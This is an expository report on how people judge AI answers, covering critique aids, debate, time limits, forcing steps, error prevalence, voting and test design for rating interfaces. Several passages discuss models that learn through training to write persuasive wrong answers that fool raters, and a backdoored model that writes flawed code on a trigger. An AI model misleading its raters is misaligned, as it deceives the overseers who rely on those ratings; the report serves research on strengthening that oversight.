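Every error that a critic reports in a correct answer is an invented one. Suppose a rater accepts each false critique with probability $a$ and rejects the answer after accepting any of them. If the critic lists $n$ errors and the rater judges them independently, then

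$$\text{false rejection rate} = 1 - (1-a)^n$$

If $a$ is 10%, close to the median for random marks in translation, a rater rejects a correct answer 10% of the time after one false critique, 34% after four, and 57% after eight. A rater who catches nine out of ten invented flaws could therefore still reject most correct answers if the list of critiques is long enough.

This calculation is pessimistic because many critiques of good answers are about style or missing details, and a rater can accept these without rejecting the answer. A team can make that easier by asking on the response form whether each accepted flaw makes the answer wrong. Saunders and colleagues asked raters how severe each flaw was, which serves a similar purpose. A team can also show critiques only for answers that the critic scores as likely to be flawed, but raters would then get no help with errors in the other answers.

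Some critiques are hard to verify. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One scientist asked Claude Opus 4.6 to verify an AI criticism of a paper's code instead of checking it by hand. Another thought the AI reviewer seemed correct but hadn't gone through all the code. If experts accept criticisms without fully checking them themselves, paid raters with less time and knowledge probably will too.

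The amount of work it takes to respond to an aid also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked AI-generated labels and found a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work. People with a less favorable attitude toward AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong labels. If a rater can accept a critique with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, the interface gives them a reason to accept invented flaws.

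Showing all raters the same critique may also make their mistakes more alike. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who shared one AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish the effect, and closer agreement would be good if the critique were right. But a shared wrong critique weakens majority voting, just as a shared wrong verdict does. Giving each rater a critique from a different model would reduce that risk.

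### Debate

Letting a second AI respond to a critic can help counter the critic's tendency to find fault. In a debate, two AIs defend different answers to a question and a judge picks one. If the AI defending the wrong answer makes something up, the other can point it out.

The results depend heavily on what the judge can see. Many early experiments used the QuALITY dataset, which also supplied Wen and colleagues' reading task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't improve the accuracy of judges who lacked full access to the passage. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single advocate when the debaters could read the passage and the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that in this setup debates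 between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

A judge who can't see the passage depends on the debaters for evidence, so some of the benefit of debate may come from the passages they cite rather than their arguments. That would fit the Google DeepMind finding that selected quotations helped raters at first and a pair of opposed arguments did not. A rater who can search the source has less to gain from a debate.

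The usual comparison, consultancy, also favors debate. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the consultant hid relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found stronger consultants made judges less accurate. An ordinary chatbot is right more than half the time and isn't instructed to defend wrong answers, so an interface can beat consultancy without beating a plain screen that shows only the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes an answer-only comparison and doesn't force the consultant to argue for a wrong answer, but its judges are AI models.

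Two newer trials recorded people's opinions before and after. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. The second trial, by Carro and colleagues, had no hidden passage. It covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

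| Trial | Aid | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both trials and consultancy didn't. In the COVID-19 trial, consultancy did the most harm to people who started with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate's gain was larger in Carro and colleagues' trial, but those judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, and the published percentages imply there were only about 90 of them. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. It also isn't clearly better than the consultancy group's, since the two groups started from different levels.

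Combining judges' answers helped more. Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had read a debate and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not raise accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues ran a test closer to a rating job, because their 192 participants knew that the AI was usually right. Each person answered four hard questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a chatbot that answered three of the four correctly. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers.

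People who read both arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, which wasn't a significant difference. The chatbot alone got 75%. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the chatbot, and in an exploratory analysis, people who read them were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. But the study found no significant evidence that the arguments made people better at judging when to follow it. People who read both arguments were also worse at estimating how likely they were to be right.

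## Do time limits and required checking steps change how often raters err?

People reject more wrong AI answers when they have more time, provided they know enough to recognize the mistake. Making them answer before they see the AI's answer often helps too. But neither measure has clearly raised overall accuracy, partly because people can also become less willing to accept correct answers. Most of the experiments tested people making decisions with AI advice. Following wrong advice resembles approving a wrong answer, but the tasks were simpler than judging a chatbot's reply.

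### Limits, pay and the time raters choose

A hard limit ends the task at a set time. Pay per item has no cutoff, but raters earn less per hour the longer they spend on each answer. At 60 cents per answer, a rater earns $18 an hour by spending two minutes on each answer and $9 by spending four. The time raters spend depends on the time limit and the pay scheme, as well as on how hard the answer is and how careful they are.

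The effect of a hard limit depends on what raters do with answers they haven't finished checking. Suppose they always reach the right verdict when they finish. If $c$ is the share of answers they finish and $a$ is the share of unfinished ones they approve, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = (1-c)(1-a)$$

| What raters do with unfinished answers | Long limit, 80% finished | Short limit, 50% finished |
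|---|---|---|
| Approve 70% of them | 14% of wrong answers approved, 6% of correct ones rejected | 35% approved, 15% rejected |
| Reject all of them | 0% approved, 20% rejected | 0% approved, 50% rejected |

A short time limit usually makes raters approve more wrong answers and reject more correct ones. Telling raters to reject anything they haven't confirmed prevents the false approvals, but in this example they would then reject half of the correct answers.

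Paying raters per item can have the same effect, because they save time by stopping early. If the response form makes rejecting an answer slower than approving it, false approvals should rise more than false rejections.

Comparing quick and slow verdicts within a study doesn't show how extra time affects errors. Raters spend longer on hard answers and also make more mistakes on them, which can make extra time look harmful. If careful raters are also slower, extra time can look more helpful than it is. Long reviews aren't necessarily good ones either, as the programmers who worked alone in the CriticGPT experiment showed.

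### Experiments that varied the time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a class. They saw facts about each student and an AI's prediction, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so that the workers had a good chance of noticing the mistake. Workers accepted 52% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant but imprecise, with a confidence interval implying that the extra 15 seconds reduced acceptance by between 1.5 and 27 percentage points.

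Extra time made no visible difference in the other 28 cases, where workers disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time. The AI was wrong in seven of these cases, as calculated from its published accuracy, so workers must have accepted at least four of the seven wrong answers on average. They probably lacked the knowledge to spot these mistakes even with more time.

Workers could not move on before the time ran out, so the experiment combined a time limit with a compulsory wait. Only 15 of the 47 workers said they had frequently used all the time available. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from workers reconsidering their answers while they waited.

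A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether to save the longer times for doubtful predictions. The table covers the cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Each case had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one wrong gave the same answer as the AI.

| Group | Time for these cases | Gave the AI's wrong answer | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 s | 38% | 61.9% |
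| Same time for every case | 17.5 s | 64% | 61.5% |
| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 s | 64% | 61.1% |
| More time when AI confidence was low | 25 s | 63% | 61.0% |
| The same, with AI confidence shown | 25 s | 56% | 61.9% |

Giving people 25 seconds instead of 17.5 barely reduced errors. Seeing the AI's prediction had a much larger effect. With 25 seconds, people who saw it made the mistake 63% of the time, compared with 38% for those who didn't. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. People who knew that the AI's confidence was low did somewhat better, but the experiment can't separate the effects of that label and the time.

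Timers can also change behavior without cutting anyone off. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) had 316 crowdworkers solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Everyone had 20 minutes for the whole session. Half also saw a session clock and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, but they could keep working on a puzzle after its countdown ended. Some people saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

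| | AI first, no timers | AI first, timers | Own answer first, no timers | Own answer first, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% | 36% | 44% |
| Average score | 77% | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Time per puzzle | 76 s | 41 s | 79 s | 55 s |

With timers, people who saw the AI's advice first worked almost twice as fast and followed bad advice significantly more often. Their average score fell only slightly, because following the AI quickly works well when the AI is right. A team that tracked only speed and accuracy might therefore prefer to show the advice first, and wouldn't notice the rise in over-reliance.

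In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people and found no significant rise in over-reliance. People who had worked with a timer kept up their pace after it disappeared. Raters used to working fast may likewise not slow down when a team removes the limit.

A time limit's effect can also depend on when in the task it applies. Swaroop and colleagues summarize *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), an experiment in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice. Shortening the time for the first answer didn't consistently make people rely more on the AI, but shortening the time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less, probably because they kept their first answer. Keeping it protects people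 from bad advice but also prevents them from benefiting from good advice.

Experts may respond to time pressure much as crowdworkers do. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology experts gave AI advice an average weight of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). These averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether the experts made more mistakes.

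### Studies with a single limit

Many rating studies give every rater the same time limit, so they can't show how the limit affects errors. This is true of the studies by Wen and colleagues and Warren and colleagues, and of McAleese and colleagues' test of comparing programs, with limits ranging from three to 20 minutes across the three. Their error rates describe performance under those limits and could be lower, or much the same, with more time.

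In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) set a far shorter limit. Raters had 45 seconds, and no calculator or scratch paper, to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was valid. The 75 raters, whose pay didn't depend on being right, received about equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and gave almost 16,000 verdicts.

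Some solutions came from a model trained with rewards only for correct final answers. The training made its answers more accurate, but the model also began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote solutions that people could hardly follow. Raters judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model had written before the training. The decline was largest on problems the model often got wrong, where a rater's verdict matters most.

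The researchers then tried to make solutions easier to check. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model wrote both correct solutions meant to convince the verifier and incorrect ones meant to fool it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included these solutions. Over several rounds, the solutions meant to be correct were right more often, and raters judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were about as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, though the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers.

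This is good evidence that the way an answer is written affects how well people can judge it in 45 seconds. Given ten minutes, raters might judge both kinds of solution equally well. A pilot study used a one-minute limit, but comparing its results with the main study's wouldn't isolate the effect of the extra 15 seconds. The pilot had different raters and different solutions, and it showed the solutions in a fixed order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

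### Steps that delay the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them. Crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time.

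In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared immediately. In the versions with a forcing step, people had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or request it by clicking a button. The table combines the three steps because their results didn't differ significantly. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and the third row is calculated from the others.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
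|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The steps reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who worked without AI were still much better at the cases it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people seem to have used the AI's correct suggestions slightly less often. A rating team would therefore get fewer false approvals but some more false rejections. The gain on wrong suggestions was larger than the loss on correct ones, which favors the steps here, but correct suggestions were three times as common.

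People rated the task about equally difficult with a forcing step (2.84 out of 5) and without one (2.86), but they found the system more complex with the step (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again, though neither difference was significant. When the AI was wrong, people did worst with the versions they liked and trusted most. Asking raters which screen they prefer could therefore lead a team to choose the one that leads them to make more mistakes when the AI is wrong.

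Most of the improvement occurred among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, whose over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. The fall from 50% to 37% among everyone else wasn't significant. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. The steps failed particularly among people who didn't enjoy demanding mental work.

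Raters could answer first in two ways. A rater with an AI checker could give a verdict on the model's reply before seeing the checker's, which adds little work. A rater without one could answer the user's question before reading the reply, but this would take far longer for anything more complicated than a short factual question.

Raters who work alone first also need enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with access to a language model from the start, only later, or not at all. When time was short, those with access from the start wrote better essays. With enough time, the trend reversed. If a team requires raters to answer on their own first but doesn't extend the deadline, they could end up guessing in a hurry and have too little time to reconsider.

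### Required questions about a language model's work

Another kind of checking step makes people answer a question about the AI's output before they judge it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. For each task, an AI produced a plan listing the steps it would follow and a draft based on that plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an illogical step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. The draft repeated any error in the plan.

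All participants first judged how ready the plan and draft were. One group then had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Then all participants judged the plan and draft again.

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse, possibly because people tired of them. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences again didn't match what worked best.

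All four groups committed to a first judgment, and even the control group had to click a button, so the benefit came from the content of the question. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists an extra click among its suggested remedies, but a click gives a rater no reason to look for a mistake. For a factual answer, a comparable question might be "Which claim would make this answer wrong if it were false?" A team would have to test that question, because nobody in this experiment judged factual answers.

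### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

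| Change | How often people followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| A medium-sized maze instead of a small one, with only a suggestion | More often |
| The AI's path drawn on the maze | Less often in the largest mazes, no clear difference in smaller ones |
| The path written out as "left, up, right" | No clear difference from a suggestion alone |
| The path drawn in another color after it crossed a wall | Never, in a group of 15 people |
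| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Less often |

The drawn path reduced over-reliance more than the larger bonus did, with estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93 in the study's statistical models. Making mistakes easier to see may work better than paying people to look for them. But every path drawn to explain a wrong exit visibly crossed a wall, and a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer rarely shows the mistake so clearly.

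A simple formula shows what this account predicts for raters. Take a rater who will approve an answer unless a check reveals an error. Let $q$ be the chance, in the rater's opinion, that the answer is wrong, $s$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, and $B$ the extra pay for a correct verdict. If the check takes $m$ minutes and the rater values a minute at $v$, checking is worthwhile when

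$$q\,s\,B > v\,m$$

Suppose the rater expects 20% of answers to be wrong, a check reveals 90% of errors, a correct verdict earns an extra 50 cents, and the rater's time is worth 20 cents a minute. The expected gain from checking is 9 cents, which pays for 27 seconds of the rater's time.

| Change from this example | Longest check worth doing |
|---|---|
| None | 27 s |
| Higher pay per item makes a minute worth 30 cents | 18 s |
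| The rater expects only 5% of answers to be wrong | 7 s |
| The bonus is 1 cent | 0.5 s |

Paying raters per item discourages checking because they could use the time to finish another item. A bonus for correct verdicts encourages checking, but awarding it requires gold labels. Paying for agreement with other raters instead rewards people for guessing what others will approve, including answers with convincing mistakes.

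A hard time limit matters only if it is shorter than the time a rater would otherwise spend checking. When it is, a larger bonus can't make up for the missing time. This may have happened in Wen and colleagues' reading task, since raters earned more for correct verdicts and used all the time they had.

Evidence on the screen helps by making the check shorter. In the example, a two-minute web search isn't worthwhile, but reading a relevant passage for 20 seconds is. This fits the earlier finding that people opened documents beside an answer more readily than links to other sites. A required step instead makes raters do some of the work whether or not they think it's worthwhile, though they can still satisfy it with a careless guess.

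The time and effort of thinking longer don't fully explain over-reliance. In the first student experiment, people had to wait for the time to run out anyway, so thinking longer took effort but no extra time. They still accepted a third of the reversed predictions when they had 25 seconds. A bonus for accuracy didn't remove over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study either.

One reason may be that $q$ is only the rater's impression. A better model rightly lowers $q$, but raters then check less, so a larger share of the remaining errors may get through. An assertive tone can also lower $q$ without making the answer more likely to be right. If the tone reduces a rater's suspicion from 20% to 5%, the rater has reason to stop checking after 7 seconds instead of 27.

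## How can a team test whether a new interface reduces errors?

A team can randomly assign raters to the old or the new interface, have both groups judge the same gold-labeled answers, and compare how many wrong answers each group approves and how many correct ones it rejects. The result depends heavily on which wrong answers the team picks and how common they are. Detecting even a fairly large improvement takes several hundred judgments of wrong answers per interface.

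### Choosing the wrong answers

Planted errors are convenient because the team knows where they are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarizes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Realistic seeded errors are hard to make. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, the first batch of errors was so easy to catch that the models quickly reached the maximum score. Litvak also doesn't know how closely the final 100 errors resemble those in real papers, so the systems might catch a very different share of real errors. The original papers also had flaws that nobody had cataloged, which is one reason the test couldn't count false alarms. A team that seeds errors therefore needs to check the unaltered answers for errors too, or it can't measure false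 rejections.

Naturally occurring errors are more realistic than planted ones, but if raters find them, the test set leaves out any error that fooled its rater. This happened with the natural bugs in the CriticGPT tests, which raters had already caught. An automatic check avoids this problem. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt each of 310 hard programming problems until it produced a failing solution, and collected 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o got wrong. Where no automatic check exists, a team can take a random sample of a model's answers and have experts check every one without a time limit.

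Testing an interface with deliberately persuasive errors shows how well raters using it catch skilled deception. But a model instructed to mislead may write differently from one that learned to mislead during training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through RLHF. This tested a detector, not raters, but an interface that helps raters catch deliberate lies could similarly fail to help them catch misleading answers that result from training.

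| Wrong answers | What they can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded | How often raters miss a known error | May not resemble a model's own errors |
| Natural, caught by earlier raters | Whether the interface helps with errors people can already spot | Leave out errors that fooled the earlier raters |
| Natural, found by tests or experts | The false positive rate for the current model | Expensive, and soon out of date |
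| Deliberately persuasive | How the interface copes with skilled deception | May not resemble what training produces |

Natural errors found by tests or experts are the best basis for the main estimate. The team should report results for seeded and persuasive errors separately.

### How common wrong answers should be

People tend to miss rare targets. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Across these comparisons, people were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but no worse at telling targets from everything else. If raters behave the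 same way, they will approve more wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones when wrong answers are rare.

This effect may be weaker for raters, who often don't learn whether each verdict was right. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people got feedback after every item. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 users of a medical labeling app judge images of skin lesions, of which 20% or 50% showed skin cancer. People who got feedback missed more cancers when cancers were rarer, but rarity made no significant difference without feedback. But according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity still increases misses without feedback if people know how rare the targets are. This may apply to raters who have heard that a model is nearly always right. All these experiments used visual tasks, so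 it is uncertain how large the effect is for people reading AI answers.

Whether an interface is worth adopting depends partly on the share of answers that are wrong, even if raters' error rates stay the same. Suppose a new interface lowers the share of wrong answers that raters accept from 45% to 35%, but raises the share of correct answers they reject from 10% to 15%. It reduces the total number of errors only if more than a third of the answers are wrong.

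| Per 1,000 answers | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals avoided | 50 | 5 |
| Additional correct answers rejected | 25 | 48 |

The interface looks good in a test where half the answers are wrong, but in a queue where 5% are wrong, it causes almost ten false rejections for each wrong approval it avoids. Reporting the rates of false rejections and wrong approvals separately lets a team work out this tradeoff for its own queue.

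Mistakes in the gold labels also matter more when errors are rare. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) rechecked 500 online comments that policy experts had labeled, and found that up to 2% of those labeled as violations might be acceptable and 8% of those labeled acceptable might be violations. If 50 of 1,000 answers were labeled incorrect, and 8% of the other 950 were mislabeled as correct, the set would contain 76 more incorrect answers. Raters who caught them would appear to be rejecting correct answers.

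Many teams also add gold-labeled items to the queue to check raters' work, which can change how raters behave. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 targets with feedback to a search task in which 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a target. People found more of the ordinary targets, without a significant rise in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets that looked like the added ones.

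*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect from a field experiment with 290 people on the same labeling app. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the unlabeled images. When half of the check items (gold-labeled images) showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of them in the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms. Both groups should therefore get the same check items, because a team that changes them along with the interface won't know which change affected the verdicts.

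### Assigning raters and running the test

Each rater should use only one interface, because habits carry over. In Wolfe's experiment, people who had judged a set of images in which cancer was rare, and received feedback, remained more reluctant to report cancer in the next set, regardless of how common it was there. The length of the gap between the two sets, sometimes a day or more, made no significant difference.

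Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took other useful precautions. They ran all the groups in their main comparison of displays at the same time, including a new unaided group in case performance had changed since the previous wave. They also analyzed only each person's first 42 ratings, so fast workers couldn't dominate the results.

The team should decide before the test how to count "unsure" responses and which raters to exclude. Epping and colleagues dropped anyone who labeled fewer than 200 images. Their four groups were similar in size, but a rule like this can bias a comparison if one interface makes careless or impatient people quit. The remaining raters would make fewer errors on average even if the interface hadn't helped anyone.

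The team should then repeat the test with new answers after raters have spent a few weeks on their assigned interface, because the benefit of evidence disappeared among practiced raters at Google DeepMind.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in the false positive rate from 45% to 35%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. For false positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, the usual approximation for the number of judgments per interface is

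$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_1 - f_2)^2}$$

This gives about 375 judgments of wrong answers per interface, not counting judgments of correct answers. Detecting a fall of only 5 points, from 45% to 40%, would take about 1,530 per interface.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but a gullible rater will approve many wrong answers and a strict one few. If each rater judges $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between one rater's judgments is $\rho$, the team has to multiply the number by

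$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 28 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.35 and the team needs about 880 judgments. The team can reduce this number by recruiting more raters and giving each fewer answers. The table assumes that 40% of the answers are wrong.

| Wrong answers per rater | Judgments of wrong answers needed | Raters per interface | Total answers per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
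| 28 | 880 | 32 | 70 |
| 12 | 580 | 49 | 30 |
| 4 | 430 | 108 | 10 |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so a team should estimate its own from a pilot. Recruiting more raters also means training more people, and ten answers each may be too few for them to get used to the screen. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, each of the 32 raters would have to judge 560 answers to see 28 wrong ones, or nearly 18,000 ratings per interface. This is why most tests use a much higher share of wrong answers than the real queue contains.

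A test of this size may still miss an increase in false rejections. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 685 independent judgments of correct answers per interface. In the 32-rater design, each person judges 42 correct answers, for a total of 1,344, but after adjusting for the same correlation, these are equivalent to only about 440 independent judgments. A team that finds no significant rise shouldn't conclude that the new interface doesn't increase false rejections, and should report the range of increases that the data can't rule out.

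The test also needs many different wrong answers. If all 32 raters judge the same 28, the team learns much less about wrong answers in general than about those 28. A statistical model that accounts for differences between answers as well as between raters gives a more accurate margin of error.

### What majority voting can do

Teams often collect several ratings per answer and use the majority verdict. If five raters each approve a wrong answer with probability $f$, independently of one another, the majority approves it with probability

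$$10f^3(1-f)^2 + 5f^4(1-f) + f^5$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters approve. The same formula works for false rejections.

| Error rate of one rater | Error rate of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 45% | 41% |
| 65% | 76% |

Voting nearly eliminates occasional errors, barely helps when raters are wrong almost half the time, and increases errors when they are usually wrong. In the example with a false rejection rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 45%, voting would prevent most false rejections but few false positives. Epping and colleagues found that voting increased errors in earlier data on blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those cells, and majorities of seven missed even more.

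Real raters aren't independent, partly because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose half the wrong answers are plain, with an approval rate of 25%, and half are persuasive, with an approval rate of 65%. The average is still 45%, and voting only lowers it to 43%, because the rate falls to 10% for plain errors but rises to 76% for persuasive ones. Persuasive errors now make up 88% of the wrong approvals, up from 72%. A model trained on the voted labels would be rewarded more consistently for persuasive errors.

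A shared AI aid can also lead raters to make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items on which all three unaided raters were right and all three raters with AI assistance were wrong. These items are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

An interface with a lower individual error rate can still do worse after voting if its raters tend to make the same mistakes. If raters on one interface each have an independent 30% chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority vote of five raters approves about 16% of wrong answers. If raters on another interface share an aid and all approve the same 25% of wrong answers, the majority also approves 25%. A team that plans to use votes should compare the voted results as well as individual error rates, with the same number of ratings per answer on both interfaces.

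Yes-or-no votes also discard information about how sure people are. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, some participants answered yes or no and others gave a probability. When the gold-labeled images matched the real mix of cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in either format. Combining nine yes-or-no answers reduced the share missed to 28%, but averaging nine probabilities reduced it far more.

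Epping and colleagues then used the gold-labeled images to correct the probabilities with the formula

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where $p$ is the original estimate and $p'$ the corrected one. A positive $\beta$ raises estimates that are generally too low, and $\alpha$ makes them more or less extreme. Correcting each person's estimates alone made the misses worse. Correcting the group averages as well reduced them to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. Raters could similarly give the probability that an answer is wrong, but this correction can't help where a persuasive answer makes everyone confident that it is right.

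### Testing a model trained on the ratings

An interface may help raters catch today's wrong answers but fail once a model is trained on the ratings it collects. To test for this, a team would collect ratings of the same answers on both interfaces, train a reward model on each set, and use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same language model. New groups of raters would then judge both models' answers to new questions.

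| | Raters use the old interface | Raters use the new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on old-interface ratings | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Model trained on new-interface ratings | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 4 shows the overall effect of switching. Groups 2 and 4 use the same screen, so the difference between them shows whether training on the new ratings made the model's wrong answers harder to catch on that screen. The team also needs gold labels to see which model makes fewer mistakes overall.

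The four groups need about 3,500 judgments of wrong answers, or 880 each. If 40% of the answers are wrong, the team needs 8,800 ratings, which would take 440 hours at three minutes each, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' human study. The team also has to pay for the training ratings and for training the models. Ideally, it would train several models per interface, because two training runs on the same ratings can produce different models. McAleese and colleagues considered such a test ideal for choosing how many problems CriticGPT should report, but too expensive, because each setting would have needed its own data collection and training.

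Epping and colleagues could use a simpler version because their models were small image classifiers. They trained 100 on each type of label. Those trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells, and those trained on averaged probabilities missed significantly fewer, so the better response form led to better models. But unlike a language model, which can change its answers to fool the people rating them, a classifier can't change the images people label.

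For language models, a team can run a test that takes less compute by skipping reinforcement learning and having each reward model pick the best of many answers from the same model, as Bansal and colleagues did. The team can then check the picks against gold labels and show the wrong ones to new raters. This shows which existing errors each set of ratings leads the reward model to pick, but not what new kinds of misleading answers a model might learn to write. If the team later trains a model with the new interface, it can add that model's wrong answers to the test set and repeat the comparison.
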